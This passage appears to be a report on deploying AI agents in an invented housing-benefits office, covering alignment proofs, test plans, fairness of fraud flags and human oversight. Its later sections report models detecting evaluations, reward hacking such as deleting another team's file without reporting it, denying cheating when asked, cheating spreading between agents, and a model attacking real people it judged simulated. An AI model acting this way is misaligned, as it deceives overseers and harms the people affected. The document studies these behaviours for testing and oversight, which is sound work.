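The agent also has to know how satisfied people would be in each predicted state. Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that it asks a random sample, and how well this works depends on q. Asking 10,000 people out of a million is enough to estimate the average for a single question, since the chance of an error of 0.02 or more is below 0.1 per cent. But if only the worst-off person counts, the same sample misses that person with probability 1 − 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.99. The existence proof leaves this case out because the agent would have to ask 990,000 people to reduce that risk to 1 per cent.

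One compromise is to maximise the average welfare of the worst-off fraction of the population, a method that *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) attributes to Fan, Qi and Xu. If the fraction is 5 per cent, a sample of 10,000 would include about 500 of the 50,000 worst-off people. However, this measure isn't a power mean, so the proof would need to be extended to cover it.

Even using the average requires a great many simulations and ratings in the proof. The planning method simulates possible next states for each action, asks the sampled people to rate them, and repeats this from each simulated state. With the numbers above, two possible actions, δ = 0.05 and a perfect world model, the agent must look 64 steps ahead under the theorem's settings. Each estimate of an action's immediate effect uses hundreds of millions of simulated states, and the total number of simulations has about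 700 digits. The agent would also have to ask more than 999,000 of the million people, because the proof needs accurate ratings throughout this tree of simulations. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that the method is resource-intensive and leave finding a more efficient one to later work.

Nobody could rate so many imagined societies, so software would have to stand in for the public. Using several models would hardly help. The 16 models that Bang and colleagues tested largely made the same mistakes, so together they were worth only 25 respondents. The best model was also weaker on surveys of populations underrepresented online. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that language models reproduced the overall spread of a group's answers reasonably well, but predicted individuals no better than simple statistical baselines. A simulated public would therefore probably be least reliable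 for finding the people worst off.

### Safe policies

Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that probably approximately aligned policies could become a primary tool for social decisions. They therefore propose a weaker guarantee, safety, that could apply to any agent, including one built on a language model whose goals nobody can inspect. A *safe* policy avoids destructive actions, defined as those after which even the best possible policy could not be expected to reach an acceptable level of welfare, ω.

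A filter enforces this by estimating the long-run welfare, Q̂, that each action makes possible. It lets the agent choose only actions for which

Q̂ ≥ γω + U_max + α

where U_max is the highest possible utility and α is a margin for errors in the estimate.

The margin grows with the world model's error. In the running example with ω = 5, an action's estimated long-run welfare must be at least 0.9 × 5 + 1 = 5.5 plus the margin. Long-run welfare cannot exceed 10, so the filter blocks every action once the margin passes 4.5. Model error alone adds 200 × √(d/2) to the margin, where d is the KL divergence, and this term reaches 4.5 when d is about 0.001 nats. This error limit is some 8,000 times looser than the earlier one. But a model with an error of 0.014 nats needs a margin of about 17, so the filter would block every action even at ω = 0, a standard that every possible state meets.

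More general results also suggest that strict checking involves trade-offs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no universal procedure can certify the safety of highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and within practical limits of computation. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a related impossibility theorem for gatekeepers that check AI agents.

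If the filter blocks every action, the agent stops. This might be acceptable for an agent that proposes tax reforms, but if a benefits office stops working, families are left without money. The office would need officials ready to take over, and someone would have to treat "do nothing" as an action with its own consequences.

The definition of safety also permits a lot of harm. It depends on the best future that remains possible, not on what this agent will do. An agent that left every application unanswered could pass the test each day if a better policy could still repair the damage the next day. Because the test uses expected welfare, it can also allow a small chance of catastrophe if the other outcomes are good enough.

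It also barely registers harm to one family. If a wrongful refusal permanently reduced one person's utility from 1 to 0, total discounted welfare in a society of a million would fall by only 0.00001 when q = 1. A function that counted only the worst-off person could register the loss, but the safety theorem excludes it too.

The formula for the filtered agent also contains a mistake. It divides the probability of each allowed action by 1 − Π, where Π is the total probability of the allowed actions, but it should divide by Π. Suppose an agent would raise the allowance with a probability of 50 per cent, keep it unchanged with 30 per cent and cut it with 20 per cent, and the filter blocks the cut. Π is then 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 gives probabilities of 62.5 and 37.5 per cent, which add up to 100. Dividing by 0.2, as the paper does, gives impossible probabilities of 250 and 150 per cent. The safety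 proof still holds after the correction, because it depends on which actions the agent can take and not on how often it takes them.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

A welfare function needs utilities that are comparable between people. Without them, the agent has only people's rankings to combine, and Arrow's theorem applies. The theorem's conditions, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, include that a method must respect unanimous preferences and compare two options without regard to any others. Rankings leave out how strongly each person feels, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring this isn't enough either if the measurements are not comparable between people.

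How people's satisfaction can be compared also limits the choice of q. If only gains and losses are comparable between people, the office can use the average. If only levels are comparable, it can look at the worst-off person. Most other values of q require ratios, such as one tenant being twice as satisfied as another.

Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make their answers comparable, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer point out. Suppose Ana reports 0.8 for plan X and 0.5 for plan Y, while Ben reports 0.3 and 0.5. Plan X wins by 1.1 to 1.0. If Ben had described the same feelings as 0.6 and 1.0, plan Y would have won by 1.5 to 1.4. People also adapt to their circumstances. A tenant who has lived with damp for years may report 0.7, while someone who has just left a large house reports 0.3 in a much better flat. An agent that relied on these numbers would help the tenant in the better flat,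 when it should help the one living with damp.

People may also exaggerate if their answers affect where public money goes. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under any rule that always picks one winner from three or more options, a voter can sometimes gain by giving a false ranking, unless one voter's ranking always decides the winner. One reply is that voters rarely know enough about other people's preferences to do this, but that reply is weaker when utilities are averaged, because a tenant can simply report 1 for their favourite plan and 0 for the rest.

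Some ways around Arrow's theorem don't require full comparisons of welfare. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the options lie along a line and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. The choice between a deadline of 14, 21 or 28 days for missing documents could meet this condition, but the earlier conflict between speed, accuracy and privacy does not. A head-count rule needs only an agreed minimum, such as a basic standard of housing, and ranks outcomes by how many people fall below it. It is simple to apply but ignores how far below they fall.

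*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) offers a method for decision processes like the one Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe. Roughly, it calculates the share of all possible policies that each person would like less than a given policy, then applies voting methods to those shares. A policy that one person prefers to 90 per cent of the alternatives can then be compared with one that another person prefers to 60 per cent, without comparing how strongly the two people feel.

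Developers of general-purpose models already use an aggregation rule, often without choosing it openly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard training on human comparisons behaves like the Borda count, which scores an option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. This favours broadly acceptable answers over ones with strong but narrower support. It also violates Arrow's condition about other options, because adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the rest. If the invented office built its agent on such a model, the agent would inherit this rule from raters who had never considered housing policy.

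A different training method wouldn't remove the need to choose. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Qiu that no aggregation method meets certain natural conditions of fairness and independence under realistic limits on learning.

### Fixed preferences and known consequences

Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that the members of society and their utilities stay the same. But over 64 annual steps, people are born, die and move, and government policy changes what people want. If a new housing programme leads people to value living near their relatives more, should the agent satisfy their old preferences or their new ones? Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that they don't know how to model changing preferences.

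They also assume that people can observe and judge an entire state of society. A tenant can say whether a higher allowance would help, but can hardly say how satisfied they would be in a country with a different tax system, rental market and population.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer treat the consequences of policy more realistically than much earlier work does. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that welfare economics until recently largely ignored gaps in knowledge about what policies do. Berdoz and Wattenhofer instead make their guarantee depend on the world model's error. But nobody can measure this error exactly without already knowing the true probabilities. They suggest using a conservative estimate, but there is little evidence on which to base one for a policy that no country has tried. They promise in their abstract that all of a filtered agent's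 actions will be "verifiably safe", but the verification can be no better than that estimate.

### Welfare and legal entitlements

Even a perfect measure of welfare would be the wrong target for most of the invented office's decisions. Suppose two families are each entitled by statute to 300 euros a month. One has savings, and the money would raise its utility by 0.01. The other is struggling, and would gain 0.08 from its first 300 euros and 0.05 from another 300. Paying each family its 300 euros would raise their total utility by 0.09, while paying all 600 to the struggling family would raise it by 0.13. An agent that maximised average welfare would therefore take the allowance away from a family with a legal right to it.

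That right has little weight in the formal account, where anything other than welfare can only break ties between equally good states. The same applies to whether the family had a chance to comment before losing its money. Berdoz and Wattenhofer require a method to accept every combination of preferences and respect unanimity. Sen proved in 1970 that such a method cannot also give two people the final say over one private matter each without sometimes ranking options in a circle. Some scholars object that this kind of final say is a poor definition of a right. Even so, an agency shouldn't expect a welfare function to protect rights that nobody has built in separately.

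One solution is to let the agent maximise welfare only among lawful actions. This fits the formal account, in which people decide which actions to delegate. But when the statute fixes the result, there is only one lawful action, leaving nothing to maximise. The office then needs assurance that the agent has the facts and the law right, which a model of society's future cannot provide.

Welfare functions are more useful when the law leaves a policy choice open, such as the order in which to clear a backlog, or when parliament sets the formula for the allowance. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) observes that a democracy has no external planner and that its political process need not maximise any welfare function. But it argues that specifying one makes policy analysis coherent.

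A simpler target may sometimes do nearly as well. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) compared cash transfers designed to minimise poverty with transfers designed to maximise welfare on the same budgets. The transfers that cut poverty to 1 per cent in every country studied achieved only 1 per cent less welfare than the welfare-maximising ones. The study defined welfare as the average logarithm of consumption, which did not require asking people how satisfied they were. The two kinds of transfer could still have given money to different people, even though total welfare was similar.

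Guarantees are also easier to get for narrower problems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that some narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, although solving them would not establish a general guarantee. The invented office could prove, for instance, that its coded formula never produces a payment above the statutory maximum, whatever income the agent enters. That proof needs no welfare function or model of society, but it would not show that the agent had entered the right income.

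## Testing the agent before it decides real cases

The invented housing office has to give the agent files and check whether it reads the payslips correctly, because a proof about the payment formula doesn't cover that step. Published benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, look like an easy place to start, since developers already report their models' scores on many of them.

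### What published benchmarks leave out

In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) asked whether any benchmark measures what a public body needs to know about an agent. They took their criteria from seven theories of administration, automation and innovation. A benchmark should be process-based, testing linked tasks in which one step supplies the material for the next. Its tasks should be realistic and either occur in the public sector or fall under the same legal demands as public sector work. It should also report what the agent costs to run and whether it treats different groups fairly.

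Realistic tasks also cover the whole process. Studies of the Dutch benefits scandal and of MIDAS, Michigan's automated system for unemployment claims, often conclude that designers focused on the decision and neglected the steps before and after it. If the housing office tested its agent only on complete files, it would not learn whether the agent notices a missing payslip.

Rystrøm and colleagues searched for papers on benchmarks for language-model agents and found 1,312 after removing duplicates. The open model gpt-oss-120b screened these for papers that introduced a benchmark and dealt with agents. The researchers also had a language model judge papers against the criteria. To check its judgements, they labelled 54 papers themselves, with two people reading each, and refined their definitions over three rounds.

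No benchmark met all the criteria. Of the papers, 20.7 per cent reported cost, 1.9 per cent reported fairness and 77.6 per cent reported neither. Only eight benchmarks were both process-based and specific to the public sector, and they covered subjects such as courts, climate finance, logistics and security, which are very different from benefit claims.

The process-based label is the weakest part of the study. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 per cent is perfect agreement and zero is what chance would produce. On this label, alpha was 62.6 per cent between two human readers but only 29.2 per cent between humans and the model. The model also applied the label much more often, to 27.3 per cent of the papers compared with 8.8 per cent for the humans, so some of the eight benchmarks may not be process-based. It applied the public-sector label less often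 than the humans did (15.2 per cent compared with 23.5), so it may have missed some relevant papers.

The main finding hardly depends on the cost or fairness labels, because only one paper in the collection reported both. The model agreed perfectly with the humans on cost and reasonably well on fairness, although the humans often disagreed about what counts as a fairness measure.

Vals AI's Public Benefits Bench, released later in 2026, fills part of the gap with scenarios about food assistance. But it scores answers to questions and doesn't test whether an agent can handle a claim from application to payment. An office can use such scores to shorten its list of suppliers, but should follow the advice of Rystrøm and colleagues to treat a missing criterion as a limit on what the score shows. Cost deserves more attention than it gets, because agents' costs can vary by orders of magnitude. At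 a million files a year, an agent that costs five cents a file would cost the housing office 50,000 euros, and one that costs five euros would cost 5 million.

### A test plan for the housing office

The office also needs its own tests, and the best ones use past files with known correct outcomes. Because the original caseworker may have been wrong, two experienced officials should decide each file afresh without seeing the old result, and a third should settle any disagreement. If the office trains the agent on its own files, it must keep the test files out of that training, or the agent may simply remember the answers.

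The number of files the office must test depends on how rare errors have to be. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* randomly chosen files, the office can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one automatic grant in 1,000 is wrong, it needs 3,000 grants without an error. If the agent makes one error, the office needs about 4,700. An agent that passes could still make up to 800 wrong grants a year if all 800,000 grants were automatic.

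The office can test for discrimination by copying a file, changing only a detail that signals a protected trait, such as a name that suggests a religion, and comparing the results for the pair. *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a method by the researcher Helwegen based on the same principle, that switching a sensitive characteristic must not change the outcome. Language models can also give different results for the same file, so the office should run some unchanged files twice to see how often that happens. The best sign of discrimination is that the differences mostly favour one group. If 40 of 2,000 pairs come out differently, and 28 of these favour the majority name and 12 the minority name, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven less than 2 per cent of the time.

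Paired files that differ in only one trait show whether the agent uses that trait directly, but not whether it uses a substitute for it. If the office changes "Mr" to "Mrs" and leaves the part-time job in place, an agent that treats part-time work as suspicious will pass the test and still disadvantage women, who more often work part-time. To detect this, the office has to compare the agent's results across real groups of applicants.

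To test whether wording changes the result, as it did with New York's chatbot, the housing office should rewrite each request with spelling mistakes, in another language, at great length and in an angry tone, without changing the facts. Rystrøm and colleagues add that a system whose decisions change with small alterations is easy to game, which favours applicants who know how. They left this kind of robustness out of their criteria only because papers define it in too many ways.

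Random samples contain too few hardship cases to test how the agent handles them. If one file in 1,000 mentions a threatened eviction, a sample of 3,000 will include about three. The office should collect or write 300 such letters, including indirect ones ("we have to hand back the keys on Friday"), and check that every one reaches an official. Even if they all do, the agent could still miss up to 1 per cent of such letters in real use. If 1,000 families a year write them, up to ten could still wait 21 days for a reply about a payslip.

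To test for political neutrality, the office can describe the same lawful cut to the agent twice, once as a left-wing government's policy and once as a right-wing government's, and compare how the agent applies the cut and explains it in letters. It can do the same with an increase. It should also ask the agent to mention the governing party in a letter before an election, which the agent must decline to do. Another test is to add a line praising or abusing the government to otherwise identical applications and check whether the agent treats them the same.

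The last test is a shadow run, in which the agent handles live applications beside the officials but its results have no effect. The officials must not see those results, since they might adopt them. Where the agent and an official reach different results, another official should decide between them without knowing which came from the agent. That official should also review some of the cases in which they agree, because both can make the same mistake. A shadow run can't show how applicants would reply to the agent, because the office doesn't send the messages it drafts, such as a reminder about a missing payslip. To learn that, the office would have to follow the shadow run with a small live trial in which an official approves every message.

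The head of the office should sign off on the pass marks before the first test. If the office sets them afterwards, a project team that has spent two years on an agent will find reasons why its score of 94 per cent is good enough. When it sets the marks, the office also has to define what it will count, because otherwise two bodies can reach different accuracy rates for the same system, as New York's technology office and comptroller did.

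| Test | Material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Past files | 3,000 files that the agent would grant | No wrongful grant |
| Paired files | 2,000 pairs for each protected trait | No more differences than between two runs of the same file, and no lean in either direction |
| Rephrased requests | 500 requests in six versions each | The same result in all six versions for at least 99 per cent |
| Hardship | 300 letters with direct or indirect signs of eviction or danger | Every letter reaches an official |
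| Political neutrality | 200 instructions and applications | Cuts and increases applied alike, and every request to campaign declined |
| Shadow run | Three months of live applications, including the busiest month for renewals | No more errors than the officials make, in any group |

These marks are strict, and an agent may well fail some at first. The supplier can then repair it, but the office needs new files for the next attempt, because the supplier will have fitted the agent to the old ones.

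### Fairness in fraud flags

"No more errors in any group" does not fully define fairness for fraud flags. Suppose the agent checks 10,000 claims from two groups for discrepancies. In both groups, it catches 80 per cent of wrongful claims and falsely flags 5 per cent of honest ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrongful claims | 400 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Wrongful claims flagged | 320 | 160 |
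| Honest claims flagged | 380 | 90 |
| Share of all claims flagged | 8.75% | 12.5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 46% | 64% |

The agent makes the same kinds of error equally often in both groups, yet a flag on someone in group A is wrong more often than it is right, while nearly two thirds of the flags in group B are right. The share of flags that are right is called precision, and it depends on how common wrongful claims are:

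odds that a flag is right = (wrongful claims ÷ honest claims) × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

For group A this gives odds of 5/95 × 80/5 = 0.84, or a precision of 46 per cent. For group B it gives odds of 10/90 × 80/5 = 1.78, or a precision of 64 per cent. The second factor is the same for both groups, so the difference comes from the first. When an agent makes mistakes and the groups differ in their rates of wrongful claims, no adjustment can make detection rates, false-alarm rates and precision all equal across the groups.

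The office could equalise precision by flagging fewer honest people in group A. To raise precision in that group to 64 per cent with the same detection rate, it would have to cut false alarms from 380 to 180, so that it flagged 2.4 per cent of honest claims. Honest people in group B would still face a 5 per cent risk of being flagged, more than twice as high, because of what other members of their group had done.

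The harm from a wrong flag falls on the honest applicant, who has to answer questions and may wait longer for money, which favours equal false-alarm rates across groups as the pass mark for flags. Precision matters more to officials, because it shows how much weight a flag deserves and how many hours they will spend on people who did nothing wrong. Rystrøm and colleagues note that equal performance across groups suits some uses, such as sorting job applications, while others, such as medical diagnosis, call for a minimum standard for every group. Spotting a threatened eviction is like diagnosis in this respect, so an office should not equalise its results by missing more evictions in the group it serves better.

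The law does not prescribe one formula for fairness. European equality law prohibits treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as well as neutral practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. If group B were an ethnic minority, its members could point out that the agent flags 12.5 per cent of their claims and only 8.75 per cent of group A's. The office could reply that honest applicants are equally likely to be flagged in both groups. It would still have to justify the checks, so it needs to keep all these figures on file.

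The office also has to check how the 5 and 10 per cent figures were produced. If 10 per cent of claims are wrongful in both groups, but officials have examined every claim in group B and only half of those in group A, the files will show 10 per cent for B and 5 per cent for A. An agent trained on those files will treat group B's claims as twice as likely to be wrongful, when officials only examined them more often. The only reliable remedy is to investigate a random sample of claims from both groups equally thoroughly.

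Some governments have skipped even the simplest checks. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that has examined welfare-fraud algorithms in five European countries, learned from Rotterdam that the city had never run code to see whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Rotterdam's model affected migrant mothers in deprived areas most. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that the city could have found such biases before using the model by examining the categories built into it and their history in Dutch welfare policy. Someone who knows the subject can do this by reading the data fields, without any test files.

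### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took far more care. In 2021 the city began an experiment to show that AI could detect welfare fraud ethically and effectively. It built Smart Check, a model that flagged social assistance applications that seemed to need investigation. Smart Check was a scoring model rather than an agent, but the housing office's fraud flags would raise the same difficulties.

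The city built several protections into Smart Check, which relied on just 15 data points. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register on Overheid.nl, the city documented all the data behind an assessment, and an employee of the enforcement department checked each label the model gave. The city also tested the model for bias before using it on anyone, and revised it after the results showed bias. When a reporter from Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in 2023, the city handed over everything at once because it was confident it had built a fair system.

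The pilot ran from April to July 2023 on live applications. Smart Check labelled each one "research-worthy" or "not research-worthy", and the city planned to decide afterwards whether this served its citizens better. According to a project summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, biases remained in real use, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system as a result. Officials in the welfare department, who had spent a great deal of time and money following the recommended practices, also found that the model was not effective.

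The model's reliance on old files is one likely reason. A revision can remove a bias among the people in those files, but the next few thousand applicants may not resemble them. The files also recorded which applications officials had thought worth investigating and what they had found, so they reflected the officials' habits. Leaving gender out of a model does not prevent bias against women, because other data can act as a proxy for gender.

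A small pilot may also miss a bias against a small minority, even if it reveals an equally large one against women. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 8 per cent in one group and 5 per cent in another, an office needs about 1,100 honest claimants from each group. If one group makes up a twentieth of applicants, the office needs more than 20,000 applications to find that many.

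The experiment left people divided over whether anyone should build such systems. In *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, Guo and Geiger (2025) took the failure as a reason to ask whether these programs can ever be fair. Hilde Weerts, who studies fairness in machine learning, told Cursor in *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, partly because no one can be certain of it until it has happened. Weerts wants governments to address the causes of discrimination instead of adding a correction at the end, and suggests that preventing fraud in the first place might be a better aim. Weerts found it difficult to say whether such algorithms should be given up altogether, but Amnesty International has fewer doubts about giving them up, given the government's record.

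People on benefits are sceptical too. *Automatically disadvantaged?*, from the Max Planck Society, describes a study in which even a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust in AI only slightly. People who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated that trust, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Most city officials do not receive benefits, which is a good reason to put recipients on the panel that sets the pass marks.

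Amsterdam's tests worked. The city ran a limited pilot, looked for bias in the results, found it and stopped, which Robodebt's managers never did. Its officials could also say that investigations continued after Smart Check ended, and that nobody had measured the biases in human selection as carefully. That is a fair defence of the testing, but after years of careful work the model was still no better than the existing method. A housing office with less money and patience should expect the same result, which is one more reason to limit its agent to specific discrepancies that an applicant can explain.

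### When the agent suspects a test

Smart Check could not tell a pilot from ordinary use, but modern language models often notice signs of a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers cannot guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, and that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor them are weakening. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports the institute's finding that, in a test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. Changing supplier would not remove the problem, because Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect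 safety tests* (2026).

A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that this suspicion influenced its choices, and found them in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But the company gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

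In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, the reverse of the obvious fear that agents behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

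Another experiment suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating, and the model cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result fits OpenAI's in one respect, since the added line told the model both that it was being tested and what the test was about.

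The housing office therefore cannot predict the agent's real conduct by subtracting a few points from a test score, because it doesn't know whether the score is too high or too low. It can make the tests harder to recognise by including the coffee-stained scans and irrelevant letters found in real files, and by avoiding blacked-out names, round incomes and a single dramatic problem, which look artificial. The office should give the agent the two files in a pair in separate sessions, because an agent that sees both will easily guess that the test is about discrimination. The shadow run is the best safeguard because it uses live applications. If the agent makes far more or far fewer errors there than on similar past files, the office should stop relying on the earlier tests until it understands why.

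An agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can harm real people. During one of AISI's own security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that it was only in a simulation. If a supplier tells the housing office that its agent ignored an eviction letter because the letter was obviously invented, the office should still count this as a failure, because the agent might reach the same conclusion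 about a real family's letter.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work, by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured. This is called reward hacking, or cheating. The housing agent described earlier, told to clear the backlog by Friday, would be cheating if it closed every incomplete file and reported an empty queue.

The security company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

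| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences are large enough to matter when an office chooses a model. Grok 4.7's developer should have to explain the result before an office uses the model on benefit files.

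Small gaps are weaker evidence, because the plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers.

The rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. On peralice's own unfinished benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30 per cent of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10 per cent. Both sets of scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, which most housing files do not, so multiplying 4.1 per cent by a million files would not give a meaningful estimate of how often an agent would cheat on them. If Fable 5.2 cheats less when it detects that it is being tested, its rate on any recognisable test may understate how often it would cheat on real cases.

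Cheating can make the results of other tests look better than they are. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions or read the answers from the test system's own files. Strict instructions and a threat of failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more under some of these prompts. Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is not much use either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI caught all five models it tested on similar tasks cheating, and that most did not admit it when asked. The housing office should therefore keep the correct outcomes on a system that the agent cannot reach,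 and have officials read the full log of a random sample of passes as well as the failures.

Testing one agent at a time may miss cheating that spreads between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see a record of their teammates' work. The share that cheated was 33 per cent in the first round with an empty record, and 94 per cent among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, because most agents copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". If the housing office runs many copies of its agent with shared notes, it should test them together, plant one wrongly closed file in the notes, and count how many other files the agents then wrongly close.

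## Keeping officials in charge of a running agent

Tests before launch cover only one version of the agent and the files the office had at the time. Once the agent handles real applications, someone has to notice when it goes wrong and be able to intervene. Laws and guidelines call this human oversight. The term covers several arrangements that differ greatly in cost and in which mistakes they catch.

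### Approval, supervision and sampling

Under approval, the agent proposes decisions, and an official must agree before they take effect. Under supervision, the agent acts by itself while an official watches the overall results, such as the number of grants per hour and the average payment, and can stop the agent. Under sample review, officials re-examine some finished decisions to learn how often the agent is wrong and why.

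Only approval can catch an individual mistake before it reaches the applicant, so it suits decisions that the office cannot fully undo, such as refusals. Supervision can catch mistakes that change the totals. If a new version of the model began to read monthly wages as yearly ones, the average allowance would jump, and a supervisor could stop the agent after a few hundred files. One wrongful refusal would not noticeably change those totals. A sample review might find it, but only after the family had received the letter, so sampling suits decisions that the office can correct later without much harm.

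| Task | Oversight in the invented office | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Sample of conversations, especially those that did not lead to an application | A person who gives up leaves no file to check |
| Intake | Supervision of how many applications people start and abandon | A fault shows up in the totals |
| Document checks | Sample of acceptances, approval of each rejection | A rejection can decide the claim |
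| Eligibility | Sample of clear grants, an official's decision on the rest | Back pay does not reverse an eviction |
| Amount | A second program recalculates every payment, and a supervisor can stop the payment run | A computer can check every case cheaply |
| Fraud flags | An official examines each discrepancy before anything happens to the claim | Most flagged applicants are honest |
| Recovery | An official decides without the agent | The agent has no part in it |

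### What Article 14 expects of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers oversight of high-risk systems and will apply to benefit systems from December 2027. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

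| The overseer must be able to | Example in the invented office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that the agent often misreads payslips from people with two jobs |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know how often colleagues have accepted wrong proposals |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that "income confirmed" means only that the register contains a figure |
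| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Grant an allowance when the agent proposed a refusal |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stop the agent while existing payments continue |

The article does not require anyone to approve each benefit decision. It specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Supervising the agent and checking a sample of its decisions could therefore be enough when it grants clear-cut claims, but refusals would need more oversight.

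The requirement about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, is the hardest to put into practice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to make people aware of it is hard to enforce. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the housing office decides how much time an official has for each case. Article 26 requires the deploying agency to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but even a well-trained official may stop reading carefully after dozens of files in a day.

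Agencies also lack detailed standards for judging whether a system complies. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

### What checking costs

The invented office makes a million decisions a year, or 4,000 on each of 250 working days. At six minutes a case, a reviewer can check 70 in a seven-hour day, so checking every decision would take about 57 reviewers. In six minutes, a reviewer can compare an income with the register but doesn't have time to read a hospital letter and telephone the applicant.

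About 800 of the 4,000 daily decisions go against the applicant. Reviewing each of these for half an hour takes 400 hours, the same as reviewing all 4,000 for six minutes each. Either way, the office needs 57 people (63 on the payroll, allowing for leave). Reviewing the adverse decisions carefully is the better use of their time, because a six-minute check would miss many of the most harmful errors.

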